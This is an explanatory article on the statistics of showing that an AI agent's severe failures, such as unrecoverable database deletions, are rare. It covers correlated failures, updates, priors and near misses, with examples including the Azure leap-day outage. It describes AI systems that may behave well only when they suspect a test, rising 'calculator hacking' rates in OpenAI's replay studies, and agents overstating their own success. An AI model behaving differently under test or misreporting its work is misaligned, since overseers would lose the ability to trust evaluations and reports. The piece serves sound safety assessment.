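If a system behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and it suspected a random 5% of cases, the trial would need to be only about 5% longer. But a request to do something disastrous may look more like a test than a request for a recipe does, so the system might be suspicious in exactly the cases where it could do severe harm. Similar averages over hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations can't rule that out.

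A shadow run on live cases has the advantage of realism, but it blocks the agent's actions. An agent that corrects an address and then reads it back will find the old one, and could infer that its changes have no effect. Letting the agent change a working copy of the database removes this clue and allows later steps to proceed.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replayed chats are a poor guide to how agents will behave. In the WildChat study, errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work than for the rest. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model make those calls on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI also often can't restore the systems to their earlier state.

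Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' outputs. They took about 120,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on a task, from OpenAI employees' use of the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. They replayed the last part of each with the newer GPT-5.5. The simulating model had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and outputs, and some live services that it could read but not change.

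To test how realistic the result was, they showed a third model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real trajectories.

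That is impressive, but the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots about what real tools do. A plausible reply also isn't necessarily the true one. If the new model issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can copy the recorded reply, including an error message or a lost connection. If the new model issues a different command, there is no recorded reply to copy, so the simulator has the least information in the cases where new severe failures are most likely.

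Even if the simulation were perfect and none of the 120,000 trajectories contained a particular severe failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be 3/120,000, or 1 in 40,000 trajectories. If the graders recognised 80% of such failures, the bound would be 1 in 32,000. With OpenAI's allowances for ten occurrences and ten new behaviours, the threshold would be 1 in 6,000. A company whose staff gave an agent 10,000 tasks a day could have this failure every four days and still be within the tightest limit, 1 in 40,000.

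## When the count of cases overstates the evidence

The company's calculation treats 300,000 proposed actions as 300,000 separate chances to fail. That is right only if one failure does not make others more likely, the trial includes the conditions the agent will meet later, and the agent stays the same. Otherwise the company can reach 300,000 actions and still have much less evidence than 3/n implies.

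### Failures that come in batches

Suppose the agent makes its 2,000 daily proposals in 20 sessions of 100, or 3,000 sessions over 150 days. Within a session, it works from the same instructions and its own notes, so one early misreading can spoil many later proposals. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao list several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs may arrive one after another, a first failure may corrupt the program's stored data, or outside conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

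Statisticians measure clustering by the correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two exposures in the same group, such as two actions in one session. When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that one action fails if another in the same session has. If ρ is 0.1 and one action in a 100-action session makes an unrecoverable deletion, about ten of the other 99 actions would, on average, do the same.

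The **effective number of exposures** is the number of independent exposures that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in the record. To find it, the company divides its count by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of exposures in each group. Here the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 300,000 actions are worth about 27,500, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. If deletions come about eleven at a time, an agent with a given failure rate has only an eleventh as many sessions that contain one, so it gets through a trial undetected far more easily.

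| Correlation within a session | Effective number of exposures | Upper bound after 150 clean days | Clean days needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 151,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 27,500 | 1 in 9,000 | 1,635 |
| 0.5 | 5,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,575 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 |

With a correlation of 1, either every action in a session fails or none does, so the company can count sessions instead of actions. Counting sessions also means nobody has to guess ρ. After 3,000 clean sessions, at most 1 session in 1,000 contains a failure, with 95% confidence. At 20 sessions a day, that is at most one bad session every 50 days on average, the same interval the managers accepted for single deletions. Clustering therefore leaves the bound on the frequency of incidents unchanged, but each incident could destroy a hundred records instead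 of one. The managers need to decide whether their limit applies to incidents or to deleted records.

Sessions may depend on each other too. A faulty overnight import of customer data could spoil all 20 sessions the next day. Ladkin would exclude from the statistics any run that did not start from the usual state, and restarting a system may not restore that state. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers.

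### Why a clean run cannot reveal the correlation

The correlation describes whether failures occur together, and a clean run has no failures to compare. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that makes the difficulty exact. It has two unknowns, the failure rate p and the chance λ that one failure leads straight to another. For small p, the chance of a clean run of n actions is approximately

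e^(−n(1−λ)p).

The record therefore gives a bound on (1−λ)p, not on p alone. Suppose one agent fails once in 100,000 actions and its failures come singly. Another fails ten times as often, but after each failure it has a 90% chance of failing again on the next action. Both have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 clean actions. If λ is 1, every action has the same outcome as the first, so later actions add no information.

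Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They also find that in some circumstances a run with a few failures justifies more confidence than a clean one. This can happen because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster.

The company can estimate ρ from less serious errors. If 99.9% of proposals are correct, the 150-day record contains about 300 mistakes, most of them trivial. If they are spread over nearly 300 sessions, that would suggest a design effect close to 1. If they are concentrated in 30 sessions, with ten in each, that would suggest a design effect of about 10. This estimate assumes that severe errors, such as unrecoverable deletions, cluster in the same way as trivial ones, such as misspelt street names. They may not, since a misunderstanding about which accounts are duplicates could affect a whole batch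 of merges.

The same formula applies if the company tries to enlarge its count by running the agent several times on each case. Suppose it runs 30,000 cases ten times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same case is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 300,000 attempts are worth about 54,500. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report this correlation, called the intraclass correlation coefficient, when they test agents repeatedly on the same tasks. In its experiments on two sets of test tasks, the stability of the results varied considerably with task difficulty and model ability, so a correlation measured on another agent would be unreliable.

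### Dates that more traffic does not bring nearer

A 150-day trial that starts on 1 March ends on 28 July. It contains two quarter-ends but no year-end, when the company's accountants close the books and staff clear out old accounts. If the start date were random, the trial would have a 41% chance of including 31 December and about a 10% chance of including a leap day. Ten companies that pooled their records could collect 300,000 actions in 15 days, but the chances would fall to 4% and 1%.

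Even a trial that includes the year-end covers it only once. If all the year-end work depends on one condition that either causes a failure or does not, that work counts as a single exposure. With n = 1, the exact formula for a clean run gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of failure, so one uneventful year-end rules out hardly anything. To reduce that bound to 1 in 100, the company would need about 300 clean year-ends.

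Pooling can also hide faults that take time to build up. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies of a program running for an hour each do not show that any copy can run for two hours. They describe a program that works correctly 65,535 times, then fails because its counter has reached its maximum and returns to zero. A single database agent with this fault would fail on day 33 of its trial. If ten companies each ran a copy for 30,000 actions, none would reach the limit, and together they would have a clean record of 300,000 actions.

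A leap day caused a large failure of this kind at Microsoft. Its cloud service, Windows Azure, ran customers' programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing a physical server. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year and calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so new machines could not create the certificate and failed to start properly.

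Azure's automatic recovery then spread the problem. After three failed starts, each with a 25-minute wait, the software on a server marked its hardware as broken. Azure moved the server's virtual machines to other servers, where they again failed to create new certificates. A safety threshold stopped this process before it could take down whole clusters of about a thousand servers. Less than three hours after midnight UTC, Microsoft blocked customers everywhere from starting or changing their services, which it had never done before.

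The fault affected one day in 1,461. If Azure created the same number of certificates every day, their long-run failure rate would be about 1 in 1,461. An engineer who had watched 300,000 succeed in the summer would have calculated an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, which is 68 times too low. Watching 3 million succeed would have made the error ten times larger.

Some faults depend on how long a machine has been running. In 2015 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, issued an order about one such fault in the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, making the unit shut down its generator as a precaution. (A counter that adds one every hundredth of a second reaches 2^31, a common limit in software, after about 248.6 days.) If all four main units had been switched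 on together, they would shut down together, even in flight, and the pilots could lose control.

The order covered 28 American aircraft. If all of them had run continuously for 247 days, they would have logged about 166,000 hours without this failure, and the rule of three would have given a bound of one failure in 55,000 hours. Each would have lost power about a day later. The four units would not have protected against this, because they shared the same fault and starting time. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, before it had caused an accident. The database company's 150-day trial would stop 98 days too early to find a similar fault in its agent.

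Airlines had to switch the aircraft's power off completely at least every 120 days. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced this rule with a requirement to install corrected software. Similarly, the company could restart the agent before it runs continuously for longer than it did in the trial.

To test known dates, the company can change the clock on its duplicate database and give the agent last year's closing work. Microsoft recommends watching systems from 28 February to 1 March in leap years, and from 30 December to 1 January, because some programs cannot handle a 366th day. Such tests take hours instead of years, but they cover only the dates and limits someone has thought of.

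### When only one action in a hundred is dangerous

Correcting a postcode can't destroy a customer's record. Suppose only 1% of the agent's actions, such as merges and account closures, could cause an unrecoverable deletion. The 300,000 clean actions then include only 3,000 of these, so the upper bound on the deletion rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 such actions.

This agrees with the overall bound of 1 in 100,000 as long as dangerous actions remain 1% of the total. If their share changes, the company has to recalculate the overall bound from the 1 in 1,000 figure.

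| Share of actions that could destroy data | Upper bound per action | At 2,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | one deletion every 50 days |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | one every 10 days |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | one every 2.5 days |

If the company expects 5% of actions to be dangerous after release and wants to keep its limit of 1 in 100,000, the trial must contain 15,000 dangerous actions. At the trial's rate of 20 a day, that would take 750 days. The 297,000 harmless actions make the report on the trial look more impressive but add no evidence that failures are rare.

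Dangerous actions also differ from one another. If only 300 of the 3,000 were merges, the bound for merges alone is 1 in 100. The overall bound can rise by as large a factor as the share of the fastest-growing kind of action does. If merges grow from 0.1% of all actions to 1%, the bound rises tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, because all the risk that the clean run couldn't rule out might be in merges. The record gives no bound for an action that the agent never proposed in the trial.

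Ladkin gives an example with only one new input. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developers know the combination and avoid it, so their records contain no such failures. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail repeatedly, even though the inputs otherwise match the developers' records.

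Changes in ordinary use are usually less extreme. In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, the change in users' requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would by itself have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would raise the company's bound from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000. But the study covered a series of similar chat models, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

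### Whether an update restarts the count

If the supplier replaces the language model behind the agent on day 100, the first 200,000 clean actions are evidence about a version the company no longer uses. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier data.

This may be too strict for conventional software, where engineers can sometimes show exactly which functions a change affects, but it is reasonable for an agent built on a language model. Retraining alters the numbers the model uses to compute all its outputs, and the agent reads its prompt, or standing instructions, before every proposal. A sentence added to prevent careless merges might also change how the agent closes accounts.

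In the replay study, more than half of the 20 rates of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and calculator hacking roughly tripled. None of these behaviours resembles an unrecoverable deletion, so the figures can't predict what an update would do to the database agent. But an agent that fails half as often as the company's limit allows would exceed that limit if an update tripled its failure rate.

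Rates also changed while the model kept the same name. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, they varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. During these periods, OpenAI was updating its standing instructions and making other adjustments, and users' requests were changing too. The study can't separate these causes.

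Frequent releases make a long trial difficult. OpenAI deployed the four models in the study about ten weeks apart on average. A company that adopted each new version at once would have an average of 70 days, or 140,000 actions, to test each one. Even if no failures occurred in a trial, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 47,000. To reach its limit, the company has to keep the model, the prompt and the agent's tools fixed for 150 days, and then go on using that same version. This delays improvements and security fixes.

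Rolling back to an earlier version is also a change. While repairing the leap-day fault, Microsoft's engineers restored older software on seven clusters that were partway through an update. They had tested the package on one server and seen the virtual machines start normally, but had not checked the network connections. The package combined the older software with a networking component written for the newer version, so a good record for each part would not have covered the combination. When the engineers installed it everywhere at once, every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its connection, including those the leap day had not affected.

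The company can keep its count of cases if a change, such as moving old logs to cheaper storage, clearly cannot affect the agent's proposals. Redesigning the screen on which staff review proposals also does not change the failure rate, but it may change the share of failures that staff recognise, so the company would have to plant failures again to measure that share.

Evidence about a safeguard can also remain valid when the agent changes, provided the safeguard stays the same. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a small, separate monitor for driverless cars that blocks any manoeuvre unless the main software sends it sensor readings showing the manoeuvre is safe. For the database, a separate program could refuse every deletion until it has confirmed that a working backup exists. Evidence that this program works would still apply with a new language model,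 but it would have to come from tests of the program itself. If the agent never proposed an unrecoverable deletion during the trial, the trial did not test whether the program would block one. The next section covers other ways to carry evidence from one version to another, including formal proofs.

After any other update, the company can still reuse its reviewers' work by restoring the database to its state before each recorded action and letting the new version propose a change. If the new proposal matches the old one, the earlier judgement still applies. If 2% of the proposals differ, staff must review 6,000, which is three days' output. The company then has evidence from 300,000 of the new version's actions without waiting another 150 days, provided the supplier did not use those cases to improve it. Within a session, the replay is exact only up to the first different proposal, because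 later steps may depend on it. Replaying cases from March to July also gives no new evidence about the year-end.

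## How earlier evidence changes the length of trial needed

The 150-day figure doesn't account for what the company knew about the agent before the trial. A shorter trial seems reasonable if the same agent has already looked after ten similar databases without a loss, and a longer one if its last three versions all destroyed data. The company can use Bayesian statistics to calculate the effect of this earlier evidence. It expresses its beliefs about the failure rate before the trial as a probability distribution, called the **prior**, then uses the trial's results to update the prior to a new distribution, called the **posterior**.

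### Updating a belief after a clean run

To update the prior, the company multiplies the weight on each possible failure rate p by the chance of the observed record at that rate. For a clean run of n actions, that chance is e^(−np), so high rates lose most of their weight. The company then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The arithmetic is easiest with a gamma prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to

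p^(a−1) × e^(−bp).

The company chooses a and b to fit its beliefs. Multiplying by e^(−np) replaces b with b + n, and each failure in the run would add 1 to a. The distribution's average is a/b, so the prior works like an earlier record of a failures in b actions.

Suppose the company chooses a = 1 and b = 100,000. When a is 1, the prior has the same effect as b clean actions. After n clean actions in the trial, the probability that the failure rate is above the tolerable rate p0 is e^(−(b+n)p0). This falls to 5% when b + n reaches 300,000, so the trial needs 200,000 actions and takes 100 days instead of 150.

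Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the same method to predict how long a program will go on working. Averaged over the posterior, the chance of m more actions without a failure is

((b + n) / (b + n + m))^a.

An observer with no prior knowledge can be modelled as giving every failure rate the same weight, which means setting a to 1 and b to 0. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another m hours is then n/(n + m), which is only one half when m equals n.

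After 150 clean days, the database agent has a 50% chance of going another 150 days without an unrecoverable deletion and a 29% chance of going another year without one. With the same flat prior, the probability that its failure rate is below the company's limit is 95%. These figures are consistent because an agent well below the limit can still fail within 150 days. An agent at the limit makes an average of three such deletions in that time, and an agent with a third of that rate makes an average of one.

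### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini considered the rule that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, each system that has to meet the rule would have about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. But an observer with no prior knowledge would have to watch a program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

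A strong prior shortens the test only by assuming most of the conclusion. In another of their examples, the program should have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, after a failure-free test of a thousand hours. A gamma prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 gives this result, but an observer with that prior already believes, before any testing, that the program has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The thousand failure-free hours add about four percentage points.

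NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion without priors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for one failure if they ran ten copies, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not make the trial short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Successive repairs improve reliability less and less because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some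 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The last repair may also have introduced a new fault.

### Good process, proof and redundant versions

When testing cannot supply the evidence, developers often point to their methods instead. If a method has produced n products and all of them met the requirement, then, starting from a flat prior on the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because it assumes the new product is the same kind of thing as the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

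Even a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification leaves doubt about the failure rate, because the proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true rate could be anything. The proof also applies only to a description of the program and its surroundings. A proof that the database agent never deletes a record without a backup doesn't help if the description counts a corrupted file as a backup. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They complain that proof tools have improved but nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. We would need those figures to choose a prior based on a proof.

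Redundancy works well against worn-out hardware, so engineers have tried it with software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. In Butler and Finelli's example, each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. A system running once a second would then fail about once in 90 million hours. If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, it would fail about once in 280 hours.

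Experiments suggest that redundancy helps, but less than it would if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Measuring how often versions fail together is no easier than measuring how often the whole system fails. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of showing it. The database company would get only weak redundancy from a second agent that checks the first if both use the same language model.

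Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but not one stronger by the several orders of magnitude that some applications need. In 2011 they added that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, although many people cite them for one. The reliability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and some requirements have become even harder to demonstrate. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for its predecessor at Sizewell B.

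They also said that a new version of their article would put more weight on confidence in a claim, including the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how much this can help. Suppose the assessor is 50% sure that the software has no such faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did have some. After t hours without a failure, the software's chance of surviving another t hours is at least 83%, compared with 50% under a flat prior. If the assessor starts out 90% sure, the chance is at least 97%. This is the best of the replies, but it works only for software simple enough for someone to honestly be 50% or 90% sure.

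### Priors meant to express ignorance

An assessor with no strong evidence may prefer an uninformative prior. The flat prior is the obvious choice, but statisticians also use others, such as the Jeffreys prior, which for small failure rates amounts to a = 0.5 and b = 0. The choice makes little difference when a trial contains many failures, but it strongly affects how long a trial with no failures must be.

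| Value of a (with b = 0) | 95% upper limit after n clean actions | Days to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 3.00/n | 150 |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 1.92/n | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.58/n | 29 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | hardly any |

Setting both a and b to zero, in an attempt to let the data decide, gives no usable answer when the trial has no failures, which is the case that matters here. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the weights then have no finite total. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that only two of the common uninformative priors agree with the rule of three, and recommend the flat one.

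Winkler and colleagues would use none of these priors. The result is not objective if reasonable people who claim to know nothing can choose either 150 days or 29. The priors are also implausible, because the usual ones for a probability are symmetrical and so treat a failure rate above one half as just as likely as one below it. Nobody believes that about an X-ray contrast agent, or about a database agent that anyone would consider testing.

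They prefer a prior based on what people already know. For the new contrast agent in their earlier example, they set its mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times that. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk is 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.8%. Because 0.11% is below the old agent's risk, the new agent looks safer than the old one after 167 patients.

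Most of this result comes from the prior. To fit both assumptions, Winkler and colleagues used a distribution with a = 0.042, which puts most of its weight near zero. It implies an 89% chance that the new agent is safer than the old one before anyone has received it, which could surprise even a doctor who agreed with both assumptions. The data from the 167 patients raise that chance to 96%.

Their objection to uninformative priors is sound, but the alternative requires more detail than people have. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. People who assess critical software see few products and almost never learn those products' true failure rates.

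### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor chooses a target failure rate ε, well below p0, and states only a confidence θ that the system meets it. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest probability that the system is acceptable.

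For a clean run, this worst prior has two points. It puts all of θ at ε, because a system with that failure rate is less likely to produce a clean run than any better system. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p0, because the unacceptable rates closest to p0 are the most likely to produce a clean run by luck. It puts no probability between ε and p0, because any there would count in the system's favour.

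Before the trial, the odds that the system is acceptable are θ/(1−θ). A clean run of n exposures has a chance of about e^(−nε) at the good point and e^(−n·p0) at the bad one, so it multiplies the odds by e^(n(p0−ε)). To reach a required confidence c, the odds have to rise to c/(1−c):

θ/(1−θ) × e^(n(p0−ε)) = c/(1−c).

Taking logarithms gives the length of the trial:

n ≈ ln[c(1−θ) / (θ(1−c))] / (p0−ε).

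With c at 0.95 and ε small enough to ignore, the formula gives 0.75/p0 for θ = 0.9, 2.9/p0 for θ = 0.5 and 5.1/p0 for θ = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a target a hundred times lower. For θ = 0.9, the result is 0.747/(0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109), or 69 million miles, as they published. RAND's figure is 275 million miles. The table also shows the formula's results for the database agent, with a target of one deletion in 10 million actions.

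| Confidence θ that the system meets the target | Miles without a death | Clean days for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 38 |
| 80% | 144 million | 79 |
| 50% | 273 million | 149 |
| 10% | 476 million | 260 |

An assessor who is 50% sure beforehand that the failure rate is acceptable needs a trial almost the same length as the rule of three gives. One who is already 95% sure needs no trial, because 95% is the required confidence.

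The trial is 206 million miles shorter only because the developer assumes a 90% probability that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. A car that is only as safe as human drivers has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance of driving RAND's 275 million. The 95% here is also a degree of belief about a particular car, unlike RAND's confidence level. A regulator who does not share the developer's 90% belief has no reason to accept the shorter trial.

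The method can never support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however long the clean run, because the assessor has said nothing about rates lower than that. The trial becomes very long if the target is close to p0. At θ = 0.9, a target of half the tolerable rate lengthens the database agent's trial from 38 days to 75. An assessor who can justify a more detailed prior gets a less pessimistic answer, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the results approach the ordinary Bayesian ones as the detail increases.

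A failure during the trial makes the required trial much longer. In the worst prior, θ then moves from ε to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a system that good would hardly ever fail. If the company sets that floor at one deletion in a trillion actions, a single deletion lengthens the trial from 38 days to 843, compared with 150 to 237 days under the ordinary bound.

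The most pessimistic prior depends on both the question and the record, so assessors can't reuse one prior for every question. For example, assuming that an agent is either perfect or wrong almost every time sounds pessimistic, but it would let assessors conclude that the agent is perfect after only a few error-free actions. Zhao and colleagues show that applying the most pessimistic prior for one question to another gives results that are too optimistic.

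### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same approach can be used instead of restarting the count after an update. The assessor states a second confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100%, every clean exposure of the old version also counts for the new one. If φ is lower, the worst prior includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit.

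Suppose the database agent has completed its 38 clean days with θ = 0.9, and the supplier then updates it.

| Confidence φ that the update is no worse | Further clean days needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 90% | 64 |
| 80% | 96 |
| 50% | 165 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After 69 million miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles with the new one. An assessor who is only 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. They explain that the assessor was 90% sure the old version met its target, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

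An even longer record for the old version can increase the number of miles the new one must drive. A very long clean run makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, but it is no evidence that the new one is. With φ at 80%, the miles required of the new version eventually grow with the miles the old version has driven.

For an agent built on a language model, 99% would be hard to defend, because rates of misbehaviour changed so much between models in OpenAI's replay study. Unless the company has specific evidence about deletions, it might do better to assess the new version from scratch.

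### Where θ could come from for an AI agent

Lowering θ from 90% to 80% doubles the required length of the trial, so the company needs a good reason for its figure. That reason must rest on evidence from before the shadow run, or the same clean days would be counted twice, once in θ and again in the trial.

The agent's own opinion of its work is no use as evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated the probability that they had succeeded at a task they had just finished. One agent's estimates averaged 77%, but its true success rate was 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs in their work usually reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

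A record of steady improvement is not enough to justify a shorter trial. Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the falling number of times that drivers have to take over from driverless cars. A car can improve overall even though some updates make it worse, and extrapolating the trend can't show whether the latest update did.

They suggest starting by asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, a θ of 90% would require eight earlier agents that all met the target. But showing that even one agent fails less than once in 10 million actions takes 30 million actions without a failure, or 41 years at this company. A supplier with a hundred such customers could collect that many in 150 days per agent if the customers agreed to report every loss. The supplier would also have to keep each version in use that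 long, and suppliers of language models replace them sooner.

The most promising source of earlier evidence is a part of the system that does not learn. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% on the idea that a car's machine-learning software might have a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. The database company could use the small program described earlier, which blocks any deletion without a working backup. It is also quick to test. Butler and Finelli concede that their argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them rapidly in a test, provided the testers can tell right answers from wrong ones. The company's testers can do so because they decide which backups to break.

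At ten requests a second, the program could handle 30 million test requests in 35 days. If it never wrongly approved a deletion, the flat prior, the most cautious in the earlier table, would give a 95% probability that it makes that mistake less than once in 10 million requests. The company would then have to allow for the chance that real requests differ from the test ones, or that the agent can delete data without going through the program. If the company puts that chance at 5%, θ is about 90%, and the agent and the program together need 38 clean days in shadow. At 15%, θ is about 81% and they need 76 days.

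## Estimating failures rarer than one per trial

Earlier evidence can shorten the company's trial from 150 days to 38, but some limits would still take too long to test. If its managers would tolerate an unrecoverable deletion only once in 10 million proposed actions, supporting that limit would take 41 years without one. Measuring a failure rate takes even more data than ruling it out. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to study rare events, estimates that measuring a 1-in-100,000 probability to within 10% takes about 10 million runs, because the sample has to contain about 100 failures.

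A run of n actions will probably contain no failure whose rate is far below 1/n. For the 150-day run, 1/n is 1 in 300,000. To estimate the rate of such a rare failure, researchers have to start from something the run does contain and make an assumption about how it relates to the failure.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have been a failure if one more thing had gone wrong. For the database agent, it could be a proposal to delete a record that is still in use, when last night's backup holds a good copy. The estimate is then

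failure rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a failure.

Suppose staff find 300 near misses in 300,000 actions, a rate of 1 in 1,000. Chance makes that count uncertain by only about 11% either way. If one near miss in 10,000 involves a bad backup, the failure rate is 1 in 10 million actions, which would satisfy the stricter managers.

Nearly all the doubt is in the 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad backup, which the company can't get from the run. If staff check the backups behind all 300 near misses and find every one in order, the rule of three only bounds that chance at 3/300, or 1%. Multiplying 1% by the near-miss rate gives 1 in 100,000, the same bound that the clean run gave without counting near misses. The two bounds always match, because with k near misses in n actions, the product is k/n × 3/k, or 3/n.

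The company therefore has to estimate the chance from other data. It could restore 30,000 randomly chosen records from its backups. If every restoration works, at most 1 backup in 10,000 is bad, and the bound on the failure rate falls to 1 in 10 million. This assumes that the records the agent wrongly deletes are backed up as reliably as the rest. The assumption would fail if the agent tended to mistake new accounts for duplicates, because an account created after the last backup can't be restored from it. If one near miss in 200 involved such an account, the true failure rate would be 1 in 200,000, fifty times the bound, and a 150-day run would still have a 22% chance of being clean. The company can partly test the assumption by comparing the ages of the records involved in near misses with those of the random ones.

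Waymo's figures can be used to test whether the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes also applies to driverless cars. On the company's estimates, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 1,024 crashes with an injury, 58 of them (about 6 in 100) with a serious injury or a death. Applying that ratio to the 183 injury crashes of Waymo's cars predicts about ten serious ones. There were three, and if the ratio held, chance would produce so few less than 1% of the time. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes here, plausibly because other vehicles so often hit driverless cars from behind, and such crashes tend to be milder.

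Estimates based on near-crashes can also be too low. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that near-crashes predict crashes in rare, difficult situations. Their doubt is reasonable because most near-crashes happen in common situations. A car that always keeps its distance will have few near-crashes, but it may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

### Extrapolating from the closest calls

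Traffic engineers don't need a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses, which they call conflicts, if they record how close each conflict came to a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists this as an advantage of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of observations. A common measure of closeness is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. A time to collision of zero is a crash.

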